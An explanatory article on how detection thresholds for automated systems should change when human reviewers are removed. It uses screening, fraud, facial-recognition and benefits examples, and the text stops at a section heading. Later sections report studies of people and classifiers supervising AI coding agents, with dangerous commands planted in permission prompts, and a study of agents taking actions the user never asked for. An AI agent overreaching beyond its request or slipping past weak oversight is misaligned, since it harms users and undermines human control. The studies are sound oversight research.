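# Why detection thresholds set for AI with human review fail when the human is removed

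## What a detection threshold is, and where the human stands

A detection threshold is the score above which an automated system flags a case, such as a medical scan, a card payment, a message to a chatbot or a command that an AI agent is about to run. The score rises with the strength of the evidence for some condition, such as cancer, fraud or danger, and someone chooses the threshold beforehand. The theory of such thresholds grew out of work on radar signals around the Second World War. Psychologists adopted it first, then radiologists, and machine-learning researchers much later, according to the short history in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff et al., 2025).

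Organisations often choose the cutoff while people still check the system's work. Some later let the system act by itself but keep the same cutoff. Whether this is safe depends on a few quantities, which a small example illustrates.

### One system, two thresholds

Suppose that software estimates, for each mammogram, the probability of breast cancer. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, use such a case as an illustration. With a threshold of 0.05, their imagined system flags 80% of the women who have cancer and 20% of those who do not. With a threshold of 0.02 it flags 95% and 50%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 women, 500 of whom have cancer. (Routine screening turns up far fewer; the figure keeps the arithmetic simple.)

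| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer, flagged | 400 | 475 |
| Women with cancer, missed | 100 | 25 |
| Women without cancer, flagged | 1,900 | 4,750 |
| Women without cancer, cleared | 7,600 | 4,750 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 50% |
| Precision | 17% | 9% |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here 500 in 10,000, or 5%. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive cases that the system flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of truly negative cases that it flags. Each threshold produces one pair of error rates, called its *operating point*. At a threshold of 0.05, the system misses 20% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, which at 0.05 is 400 out of 2,300.

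Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.02 finds 75 more cancers and flags 2,850 more healthy women. Every threshold involves this trade-off, because some healthy women have suspicious mammograms and some cancers hardly show. Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives a rising curve, called the *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic"). Changing the threshold moves the operating point along this curve. Finding more cancers at the same false positive rate requires a higher curve, which only better evidence or better use of it can produce.

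*The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* points out that precision changes with the base rate, even though the curve does not. If the stricter threshold is applied to a population in which 50 women in 10,000 have cancer, the system still catches 80% of them and flags 20% of the rest. That gives 40 correct flags among 2,030, a precision of 2%. Precision falls further when the target is rarer. Swets and colleagues cite a calculation that a detector of plastic explosives in luggage, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, would raise five million false alarms for each real bomb in ordinary use. They also note that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high sensitivity in the contract but no false positive rate.

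### The rule for a detector acting alone

Whether 0.05 or 0.02 is the better threshold depends on the losses from the two kinds of error, which the table does not give. Let F be the loss from acting on a case that is really negative, and M the loss from missing a positive one, each measured relative to the correct decision. Suppose too that the system acts on every case it flags, without human review.

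For a case with probability p of being positive, acting carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it alone carries an expected loss of p × M. Acting is therefore the cheaper course when the odds, p/(1 − p), exceed F/M. Bayes' theorem splits those odds into two parts. One is the odds before anyone has looked at the case, π/(1 − π), where π is the base rate. The other is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more often evidence of this strength turns up in positive cases than in negative ones. In an illustration by Swets and colleagues, an eye pressure of 30 units is about twice as common in eyes with glaucoma as in normal eyes, so its likelihood ratio is 2. Dividing by the prior odds gives the standard rule, which is to flag a case when

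likelihood ratio > ((1 − π)/π) × F/M

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived this formula in 1954 for electronic signals. Meyer and Kuchar give the same formula in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) and add that its right-hand side equals the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point.

The first factor, (1 − π)/π, is the number of negative cases for every positive one, 19 in the table. When positives are rare, a lenient threshold flags mostly negatives, so the system should require stronger evidence. This factor can outweigh everything else. For HIV blood tests, Swets and colleagues calculate that differences in base rate between the groups tested would move the best value of the whole right-hand side from about 3,000 to nearly 1, even with the harm from each kind of error held constant. The second factor, F/M, is the harm of a wrongful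 action divided by the harm of a miss, so the threshold rises when wrongful actions are more harmful and falls when misses are.

If missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as wrongly acting on a healthy woman, the right-hand side of the rule is 19 × 1/19 = 1, and the system should flag any mammogram more typical of cancer than of health. If each wrongful action counts as one unit of loss, the table's figures give a total loss of 100 × 19 + 1,900 = 3,800 at a threshold of 0.05 and 5,225 at 0.02. If a miss is 49 times as bad, the threshold of 0.02 has the lower loss, 5,975 against 6,800 at 0.05.

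The rule is simpler when the score is a *calibrated* probability, meaning that about 5% of the cases scored 0.05 really are positive. The system should then flag a case whenever its score reaches F/(F + M), which is 1/20 for the first set of costs and 1/50 for the second. The formula leaves out the base rate because a calibrated score already accounts for it. Flores and colleagues prove this in their own notation, assuming that the base rate stays the same between training and use. If a hospital moves the software to a population with a tenth of the cancers and does not recalibrate it, a threshold of 0.05 no longer corresponds to a 5% chance of cancer.

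*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* sets out the classical result that, on the same evidence, flagging cases by their likelihood ratio gives the highest sensitivity for any false positive rate and, with the right cutoff, the lowest expected cost. A true probability score ranks cases in the same order, so it does equally well.

Any threshold implies a ratio of F to M, even if nobody considered costs when choosing it. Flores and colleagues show that maximising accuracy assumes both errors cost the same. On the table's 10,000 women, a system that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate, against 80% for the threshold of 0.05. Another common default is Youden's index, which picks the threshold with the largest gap between sensitivity and false positive rate. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* criticises the index for having a built-in cost ratio that shifts with the base rate. At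 a base rate of 5%, the index weights a miss 19 times as heavily as a false positive. At 0.5%, it weights a miss 199 times as heavily, even though the cancer is no more dangerous.

### Where a person can stand

The rule treats a flag as an action. In many working systems, a person reviews the flag before the system acts, or reviews the action afterwards. That person is a second detector with their own threshold, which is seldom written down and does not always stay the same. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases to test how well technicians found cracks. Swets and colleagues plotted the results of the 121 technicians who used ultrasound, and their false positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100%.

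Under *flag review*, a person checks only the cases that the system flags. London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition this way. Cameras scan passers-by, software compares their faces with a watchlist, and officers decide what to do about each alert. The force's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists the threshold for each deployment, typically 0.64. In Brixton on 27 February, the software raised 25 alerts from an estimated 41,202 faces. Of those alerts, 12 led to an arrest and 10 led to no action.

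False alerts are rare in this system. In *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force counted ten among more than three million faces over about a year. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for under five minutes, and arrested none. BBC News reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* that eight of the ten were from Black ethnic backgrounds; the force replied that the sample was very small. The officer's review reduces the consequence of a false positive from a wrongful arrest to a short conversation or nothing, but it does not help with misses. If a wanted man walks past and scores 0.60, no alert sounds and nobody takes a second look.

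Bank staff hold the same position when they decide on payments that anti-fraud software has flagged. Douer and Meyer (2023) explain in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that the software produces too many false positives for the bank to let a flag take effect unchecked.

*Full review* means that a person examines every case and the system adds a second look. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) write in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* that most medical AI works this way. The clinician either reads the case before seeing the software's output or has the output from the start. A pathologist who reads every bowel biopsy can dismiss the software's false flags and, at least in principle, catch cancers it scored low. However, Jia and colleagues consider the evidence thin that such pairings improve results.

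With *review after the action*, the system acts at once and a person checks later. For example, a bank's software blocks card payments as they are made, and an employee reviews the day's blocked payments that afternoon. The employee reduces the harm from each false positive by ending the block sooner, but the customer has already been unable to pay at the till. The employee also won't catch fraudulent payments that the software let through, because the list includes only blocked payments.

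*Appeal only* involves even less human review. For example, a social media service removes a post automatically, and a person looks at it only if the author complains. That person can correct only the false positives that somebody contests, which may be a small share of them. US disability benefits give some idea of the gap, although officials, not software, make the first decision. Swets and colleagues report that about two-thirds of applicants who appealed a refusal won, while a legal association in Florida went to court on behalf of refused applicants who did not know they could appeal.

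At the far end, no person stands between the detection and the action. In automatic emergency braking, for example, sensors detect an imminent crash and the car brakes by itself if the driver has not. Douer and Meyer put the human contribution to the outcome at zero when this happens. Nobody is there to correct a false alarm or a miss. If the car brakes hard for a shadow, the passengers and the driver behind are exposed to the full effect, and if it fails to brake for an obstacle that the driver has not noticed either, it crashes.

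### Assistive and autonomous use

These positions cover two kinds of use. In *assistive use*, a person decides, and the system's output informs the decision. Flag review and full review are both assistive. In *autonomous use*, the output takes effect without a person deciding first, even if someone may review or reverse it later. Other bodies draw this distinction differently. The American Medical Association's guide to billing codes, *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, recognises three levels of "autonomous" software. At the first, a physician must accept or reject each recommendation, which makes it assistive as defined here. At the second, the physician has a chance to stop the action before it happens. At the third, the action goes ahead unless a physician steps in.

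Whether a system is assistive or autonomous depends on how it is used, and one product can be both. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) is the US road-safety regulator's rule on emergency braking. It carries out a law that requires new passenger vehicles to warn the driver of an imminent collision (an assistive use) and then to brake if the driver does nothing (an autonomous use).

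Software can also divide the cases. Jia and colleagues propose this for bowel biopsies, of which some 30 to 40% are normal. If the software is confident that a sample is normal, and the doctor who took it also saw nothing wrong, the report would go out without a pathologist's involvement. Every other sample would go to a pathologist. Clearing low-scoring cases so that no person sees them is called *rule-out*. A system can also have a second threshold at the top of the scale. The scores between the two thresholds then form a *review band*, and a person reviews the cases that fall in it. American law schools have long handled admissions this way, using an index of grades and test scores. A school presumes that it will admit applicants above one cutoff and reject those below another, and the committee spends most of its effort on the files in between.

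Suppose a radiologist checks all 5,225 flags from the mammography software, with the threshold set at 0.02. The hospital then moves her to other work and books a biopsy for every flag without review. The software, the women screened and the threshold are unchanged, but 0.02 may now be too low. In other arrangements, removing the human reviewer may leave the old threshold too high.

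## How the best threshold depends on the person behind it

After the radiologist leaves, how far and in which direction the hospital should move its threshold depends on what she did with the flags and whether she also saw unflagged cases.

### Alarms and people as linked detectors

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied flight decks, power-plant control rooms and automated factories, where an automatic monitor raises alerts and a human operator checks them. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the best detection and false alarm rates for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods modelled the alarm and the operator as two detectors in one system, and found that this threshold is not the best one for the pair. They concluded that designers could gain a lot by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload. It also follows that a threshold chosen for the pair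 will generally not suit the alarm once the operator is removed.

Radar engineers had started on the mathematics a few years earlier. Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, extended classical detection theory to several sensors that share a task. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007), in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, credit that paper with opening the field. They note that transferring data between radar stations was expensive at the time. A station that can send only a yes or a no needs a threshold, and the best threshold depends on how the receiver uses the message.

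*Decentralized Detection*, by Tsitsiklis, repeats an example from Tenney and Sandell in which two sensors each make a decision about the same event. The penalty is 0 if both are right, 1 if one is wrong, and more than 2 if both are wrong. Because a double error is worse than two single errors, the risk one sensor should take depends on how often the other will be wrong about the same event.

Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, set out the resulting equations. For two sensors working side by side, the formula for each sensor's threshold contains the other sensor's error rates. An engineer has to solve the two equations together and may have several solutions to compare. When the sensors work in series, the second receives the first one's message and also has evidence of its own. The first sensor then has one threshold, and the second has two,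 one for after a yes and one for after a no.

A person with an alarm is the second detector in such a series. Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which the person and the alarm are equally good and a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. On a scale where zero is neutral evidence, the person working alone should act on anything above −0.69. With the alarm installed, they should act on anything above −1.32 when it sounds and only on evidence above 0.31 when it is silent. If someone changes the alarm's threshold, the person's thresholds for the sounding and silent alarm both change.

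The best threshold depends on a detector's place in a system as well as on the detector itself, so removing the human reviewer can change it. Tsitsiklis points out that the best message for a sensor to send can be a very poor decision if anyone treats it as one. *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) gives an example in which even identical sensors should use different thresholds.

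The general equations are hard to solve, but they become simple if the person's behaviour is fixed and can be described by two error rates. The derivations below assume this, and also that the person's errors and the system's are independent given the truth. In the mammography case, this means that the radiologist is no more likely to miss a cancer if the software scored it low, and no more likely to wrongly flag a healthy woman if the software scored her high.

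### The threshold under flag review

Under flag review, the person sees only the cases the system flags. Let h1 be the share of correctly flagged cases that the person confirms, and h0 the share of wrongly flagged cases that they confirm. Let r be the loss from one review, in the same units as F (the loss from a wrongful action) and M (the loss from a miss).

Take a case with probability p of being positive. If the system leaves it alone, the expected loss is p × M. If the system flags it, there are three possible losses: the review itself, r; a positive that the person wrongly dismisses, p × (1 − h1) × M; and a negative that the person wrongly confirms, (1 − p) × h0 × F. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, price a referred case in the same way. Flagging is cheaper than leaving the case alone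 when

p × (h1·M − r) > (1 − p) × (h0·F + r)

Splitting the odds into the prior odds and the likelihood ratio, as for a detector acting alone, gives the rule for flag review:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − π)/π) × (h0·F + r)/(h1·M − r)

The standalone rule has F/M in place of the last fraction. With a reviewer, a false flag leads to one review and a small chance that the reviewer confirms it, rather than a certain wrongful action. The benefit of a correct flag shrinks much less, from M to h1·M − r. A competent and inexpensive reviewer therefore greatly reduces the harm from false flags while preserving most of the benefit of correct ones, so the best threshold is much lower.

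The flag-review threshold is instead higher than the standalone one if r exceeds (h1 − h0) × F·M/(F + M). This happens when a review takes a great deal of time or money, or when the reviewer can hardly tell positives from negatives. If r is more than h1·M, no case is worth reviewing.

### The threshold under full review

Under full review, the person examines every case. Suppose the organisation acts if either the person or the system finds the case positive. Let g1 be the share of positives that the person detects without help, and g0 the share of negatives that the person wrongly calls positive.

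If the person has already said yes, a flag changes nothing. It matters only when the person has said no. A positive case gets a no with probability 1 − g1, and then a flag prevents a loss of M. A negative case gets a no with probability 1 − g0, and then a flag causes a loss of F. The flag is worth raising when p × (1 − g1) × M exceeds (1 − p) × (1 − g0) × F, which gives

likelihood ratio > ((1 − π)/π) × (1 − g0)·F/((1 − g1)·M)

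This is the standalone threshold multiplied by (1 − g0)/(1 − g1). For a reader who detects 90% of positives and wrongly calls 5% of negatives positive, the multiplier is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. It exceeds 1 for any reader who does better than guessing, so the full-review threshold is always higher than the standalone threshold for such readers. This is because the system is in effect working on the cases that a good reader has called negative. Few of those cases are positive, so the system should require strong evidence to contradict the reader. Meyer and Kuchar have the same formula with the roles reversed, for a person deciding what to do when a good alarm has not sounded. The formula doesn't include the cost of reading because the person reads every case whatever the system's threshold is.

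An organisation that removes the person should therefore raise the threshold if it has been using flag review and lower it if it has been using full review.

### A worked example

Suppose the scores of negative cases follow a bell curve and the scores of positive cases follow an identical curve two standard deviations higher. This detector is moderately good, catching 64% of positives at a false positive rate of 5%. A miss is 20 times as bad as a wrongful action (M = 20, F = 1), and a review is 0.02 times as bad. The person has the same rates in both arrangements, 90% on positives and 5% on negatives. The table shows what happens to 10,000 cases, 100 of them positive, when each arrangement uses its own best threshold.

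| | Flag review | Full review | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold, as a likelihood ratio | 0.39 | 47 | 4.95 |
| The same threshold, as a calibrated probability | 0.4% | 32% | 4.8% |
| Positives flagged, of 100 | 93 | 18 | 58 |
| Negatives flagged, of 9,900 | 2,974 | 17 | 356 |
| Total cost with the person | 536 | 676 | n/a |
| Total cost if the person leaves and the threshold stays | 3,114 | 1,662 | n/a |
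| Total cost without the person at the re-derived threshold | 1,197 | 1,197 | 1,197 |

Under flag review, the system raises 3,067 flags, of which only 3% are correct. Reviewing them costs 61. The person wrongly confirms 149 negatives, and 16 positives go undetected because either the system did not flag them or the person dismissed them. At 20 each, those misses cost 326, bringing the total to 536. When the person leaves and the threshold stays at 0.39, the system acts on all 2,974 false flags, and the total rises almost sixfold, to 3,114. Misses fall from 16 to 7 because nobody dismisses correct flags, so a manager who tracked only misses would think the change had gone well.

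Under full review, the person and the system together miss 8 positives and act wrongly on 511 negatives, nearly all of them the person's own mistakes. These errors cost 676, and reading all 10,000 cases adds 200 at any threshold. If the person leaves and the threshold stays at 47, wrongful actions fall to 17, but misses rise to 82 and the total cost rises to 1,662. This time, a manager who tracked only complaints about wrongful actions would see an improvement.

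The example also supports Sorkin and Woods's point about tuning the alarm by itself. If the system used its standalone threshold of 4.95 while the person was still there, flag review would cost 983 instead of 536. Full review would cost 917, more than the 695 for the person working alone, because the few extra positives the system caught would not make up for the false flags it added.

The full-review figure assumes that a flag counts even when the person disagrees with it. In many workplaces the reader can look again at a flagged case and dismiss the flag. A false flag then does much less harm, so the best threshold is lower. If the second look were as reliable as a fresh reviewer with the rates above, the two corrections would multiply and the threshold would be 3.7, slightly below the standalone 4.95. A reader who has just judged a case negative is unlikely to reconsider it with such an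 open mind, so the true value is probably higher. An organisation needs to know which version of full review it has been using before it decides which way to move the threshold.

### The information that leaves with the person

Re-deriving the threshold undoes only part of the damage. In the flag-review case, it brings the cost down from 3,114 to 1,197, about three-quarters of the way back to 536. In the full-review case, it reverses a little under half of the increase. The remaining difference comes from evidence that the person had and the system lacks. The cost is at least 1,197 at every point on the system's ROC curve. To reach 536 by itself, the system would have to be a better detector, with scores about three standard deviations apart instead of two.

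How much performance drops when the person is removed depends on how good they were compared with the system. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible performance of a person combined with a yes-or-no alarm, again measured by the separation between the two bell curves. If the person and the alarm each have a separation of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. If the alarm has 2 and the person 1, together they can reach only 2.06, so removing the person reduces performance very little. The worked example is the opposite case, because the person's rates of 90% and 5% correspond to a separation of 2.9, well above the system's 2.

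These are upper limits, and they assume that the person gives the alarm exactly the weight it deserves. Meyer and Kuchar review many experiments in which people adjusted their own thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call "sluggish beta". When the person is a much weaker detector than the alarm and trusts it too little, the two together do worse than the alarm alone. Removing the person can then improve results, provided that the threshold is changed too.

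The person's time matters too. In the example, full review by the reader saves 521 over 10,000 readings compared with the system alone. If each reading cost more than about 0.05 instead of 0.02, the system alone would cost less overall, even though it makes costlier errors.

The example also assumes that a reviewer is as accurate with 3,067 flags as with 30. Kaza and colleagues instead let the reviewer's error rates worsen as the number of referred cases grows, so a single formula no longer gives the threshold. For each possible workload, their method refers the cases where review would reduce the expected cost most, then compares the total expected cost across workloads. They tested it on volunteers who classified objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not under time pressure. It did better than a policy that chose the number of referrals in advance, without regard to the evidence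 in each case. When a reviewer tires quickly, the best threshold is higher because fewer cases should be flagged, so a threshold that already accounts for fatigue will need to rise less when the reviewer is removed.

### Thresholds that follow from staffing

Many organisations never estimate F, M or r. They know how many cases their staff can check in a day, and they set the threshold so that the system flags about that many. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) formalises this practice. The user states a review budget, and the method finds two thresholds, with the review band between them, that give the most correct results within that budget. The model assumes that reviewers are always right, so errors come only from cases that no person sees. Without reviewers, the system can also get any case in the band wrong, and those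 are the cases where its confidence is lowest.

Hospital alarms show why such limits exist. Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2026), in *Partial VOROS*, consider software that warns staff when a patient may be deteriorating. A doctor in an American intensive care unit has about 12 patients on average and cannot go to all of them at once. Staff also stop responding if too many alarms are false. In a survey of critical care physicians in South Korea, the median respondent wanted a precision of at least 28.5%. Ratigan and colleagues draw the two limits as straight lines on the ROC plot and consider only operating points that satisfy both. The capacity line depends on the number of staff and the numbers of positive and negative cases, but not on the harm from either kind of error. If there are more positives than the staff can handle, the line rules out even a perfect detector.

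A limit of this kind makes sense while people have to respond to the flags. Once they no longer do, the limit is unrelated to the best threshold and can be too high or too low. In the worked example, the standalone threshold flags 414 cases in 10,000. The next table shows the result for a team that can review 200 flags and one that can review 1,000.

| | Top 200 cases | Top 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
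| Threshold, as a likelihood ratio | 10 | 1.9 |
| Total cost with reviewers | 1,219 | 713 |
| Total cost if they leave and the threshold stays | 1,275 | 1,421 |
| Direction in which the threshold should then move | down | up |

Both teams were using flag review, where, by the earlier derivation, the threshold should rise when the reviewer leaves. The small team is an exception because it had too few staff to use the best threshold for flag review. The shortage had pushed its threshold from 0.39 to 10, above the standalone value of 4.95. It hurt results so much that the system acting alone at 4.95, with a total of 1,197, does slightly better than the system and the small team together.

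A threshold defined by rank also moves in the wrong direction when the base rate changes. Suppose positives become twice as common, rising from 100 to 200 in 10,000. Under the standalone rule, the threshold should fall from 4.95 to 2.45. But if the system flags the top 200 cases, its threshold rises from 10 to about 12, because more cases have high scores while the number flagged stays the same. This was unavoidable when reviewers had limited time, but in autonomous use it means the system requires a higher score before acting even though the danger has grown.

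### When the person and the system make the same mistakes

Independence is the weakest assumption in both derivations, because a radiologist and a program examine the same image, and a small tumour in dense tissue is hard for both to detect. Sorkin and Woods allowed for this in 1985 by giving their operator and alarm partly correlated evidence. Dependence also makes the general theory much harder. Viswanathan and Varshney report that, with dependent observations, the best rule for each detector need not be a simple threshold on its own likelihood ratio. Tsitsiklis notes that finding the best rules is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general) even with two sensors.

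Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, narrow the question by keeping the software's threshold fixed. They assume a mathematical form for the correlation between its scores and the radiologist's, then derive the ROC curve of the pair under two arrangements. In what they call "believe the negative", a case counts as positive only if both the software and the radiologist find it positive, as in flag review and rule-out. In "believe the positive", a positive from either is enough, as in full review where a flag is decisive.

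They prove that when both must agree, the pair performs better if their scores are strongly correlated on cancers and weakly correlated on healthy women, and that the opposite pattern is better when either is enough.

In the worked example, the system flags 93 of 100 positives under flag review, and the person can recognise 90 of 100. If their misses are independent, about 84 positives are caught. If all of the system's misses are among the person's, 90 are caught, because the person would have missed those cases anyway. Under full review, overlapping misses are harmful, because the system is there to find what the person overlooks. If it flags only positives that the person has already found, it adds nothing.

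Mastrianni and colleagues measured these correlations in three sets of mammograms. The correlation between software and radiologist was 0.09 on images without cancer and 0.40 on cancers in data from Emory University in Atlanta, 0.07 and 0.67 in data from Stockholm, and 0.29 and 0.45 for one reader in a Dutch study. The Emory and Stockholm values are rough because the radiologists there recorded only a coarse grade or a yes or no. In all three sets, though, the software and radiologists agreed more about cancers than about images without cancer, a pattern that favours flag review and rule-out and counts against full review.

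The Stockholm data show this effect. The researchers recalculated the results as if software had cleared the lower-scoring half of the healthy women, along with any cancers that scored equally low. The radiologist's false positive rate fell from about 11% to between 5% and 6%, depending on breast density, and her sensitivity fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points. She had also missed nearly all the cancers that the software would have cleared. The calculation assumes that radiologists would keep reading as before, which the researchers consider unlikely because radiologists change their thresholds when the share of cancers among their cases changes.

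Correlation also changes the best thresholds, because it makes the person's error rates vary with the system's score. The flag-review formula depends on how the person handles a case right at the threshold. The system has only weak evidence for a positive case there, and if the person and the system are correlated, the person will often have weak evidence too. The table applies the Emory and Stockholm correlations to the worked example, assuming that the person's evidence also follows bell curves.

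| Best threshold, as a likelihood ratio | Independent errors | Emory correlations | Stockholm correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag review | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Full review | 47 | 365 | no flag is worthwhile |
| System alone | 4.95 | 4.95 | 4.95 |

The flag-review threshold rises a little but remains far below the standalone one, while the full-review threshold moves much further away from it. With the Stockholm correlations, no score is high enough to justify a flag against the person's judgement. She would almost certainly have recognised a real positive with a very high score, so if she has said no, the case is probably a negative that happened to score high. A system tuned to work behind such a reader would hardly ever flag anything, and it would be close to useless once she left unless someone lowered its threshold.

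Correlation therefore changes how far the best threshold moves in each case, but not the direction. It affects how much the person was contributing, not how well the system performs alone. In the Stockholm data, the software was the better detector, with an area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfection) of 0.91 against 0.85 for the radiologists. When it cleared only the lowest-scoring women and left the rest to a radiologist, the pair generally did worse than the software alone. At Emory, the radiologists were better, 0.85 against 0.79, and no threshold could fully make up for removing them.

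An organisation using the flag-review formula therefore needs the reviewer's confirmation rate on borderline cases, which an average over all cases will overstate. In the example, the reviewer recognises 90% of all positives. With the Emory correlations, she would confirm only 79% of the positives that score right at the threshold, and with the Stockholm correlations only 70%.

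## How much human reviewers catch

The formulas for flag review and full review both need the reviewer's error rates, which the worked example assumed. Organisations often assume these rates too and seldom check them. A log of past decisions doesn't help much, because nobody knows which of the approved cases were harmful. To measure a catch rate, someone has to plant cases whose true status is known, or review old decisions with better information.

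### Tests with planted cases

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, describes a test of people supervising Claude Code, the company's software-writing agent. In manual mode, the agent asks the user's permission before it runs a command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). An automatic classifier, which Anthropic was about to put in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%).

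The testers also got worse as they went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

In Anthropic's counts, the testers were also more likely to miss commands that the classifier missed. They stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (5%). If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Their overall rate of 13.6% therefore overstates how useful they were as a backup to the classifier.

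The study is good evidence that a catch rate can be very low, but 13.6% may not be the rate for developers at work. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment where a destructive command could do them no harm, and a developer connected to a live customer database may review commands more carefully. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who didn't. Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product, a week before making it the default for most subscribers.

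In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone shows little about how carefully they review, since most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because users may reject a plan when they want something different. Still, the gap suggests that attention depends on the kind of decision, and that a catch rate measured on one kind may not hold for another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that their oversight varied with risk, task importance, trust and time pressure.

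Reviewers did much better in a smaller, independent study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people from outside the software industry to allow or deny each of 18 actions that an agent proposed during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked about 60% of those seven and 6% of the legitimate ones. Their catch rate was lowest for a phone call to the airport (12%) and highest for a public post announcing that the user was travelling (79%).

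Several things could explain the difference from 13.6%. Overreach made up 39% of the actions, and the day ended after 18 prompts, so participants had little time to get used to approving. The actions were also milder, and someone who lets an agent add $12 of travel insurance may want it.

Yan's other two groups show how much the review arrangement matters. For the second group, of 44 people, a model let eight harmless actions through and passed on the remaining ten, including all seven cases of overreach. This is flag review with a precision of 70%. Participants blocked 54% of the overreach and, by calculation from Yan's figures, blocked the three harmless actions about 11% of the time. The third group, of 35 people, wrote standing rules in advance and mostly chose "ask me". When prompted about the overreach, they approved 67% of it, compared with 40% in the first group. Yan treats that comparison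 as exploratory because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so reviewers' own impressions are a poor guide to how much they catch.

Noticing an error does not always change the reviewer's decision either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors (55% of large ones and 29% of small ones) and 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings in 21% of the instances with a planted error and 17% of those without one. The rates in the formulas describe the reviewer's final decisions, so a test that counts only disagreements will overstate them.

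### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Old decisions are another source of evidence. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the program looked for discrepancies between claimants' records and the wages their employers reported, then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 to 14 days, the program recorded a finding of deliberate fraud. It could then demand repayment with penalties, intercept tax refunds and start the seizure of wages. One claimant received a bill for $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties.

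MiDAS followed fixed rules and had no adjustable score, but its findings are still useful here because some took effect without a staff decision while others went to an investigator. The agency later re-examined 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had resolved alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled.

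If the two groups started with the same mix of real frauds and false alarms, investigators would have raised the precision of the findings from 15% to 56%. To do that, they would have had to confirm real frauds at about seven times the rate at which they confirmed false alarms. For the reviewer in the worked example, the ratio is 18.

The groups probably differed from the start, though, because the agency did not choose at random which cases to send to an investigator. The cases it sent may have been stronger or weaker than the rest. The review also left out 4,955 cases that claimants had appealed, and people with a good defence may have been more likely to appeal. A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. According to the agency, people in most reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud, and the program could not judge intent.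 The comparison is consistent with investigators having filtered out many false findings, but it cannot establish their error rates, and it does not include a count of the cases they dismissed.

Many accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier, partial review. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had by then re-examined 22,427 computer-only cases and overturned 20,965. The headline of Michigan Public's *State review* gave the figure as the share of all the state's fraud findings that were wrong, and *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) repeats it as the system's error rate. If the final count of 40,195 includes those first cases, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest, which brings the reversal rate down to 85%. With the investigators' cases included, the rate is 70%.

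The line between the groups was unclear. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published three months before the final results, the agency counted about 28,000 cases with "some level of staff involvement", more than it later listed as going to an investigator. The court found files in which an employee had opened a case and the program had then moved it from pending to closed within seconds, so a record of staff involvement is poor evidence that a person reviewed the case.

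### Why reviewers miss things

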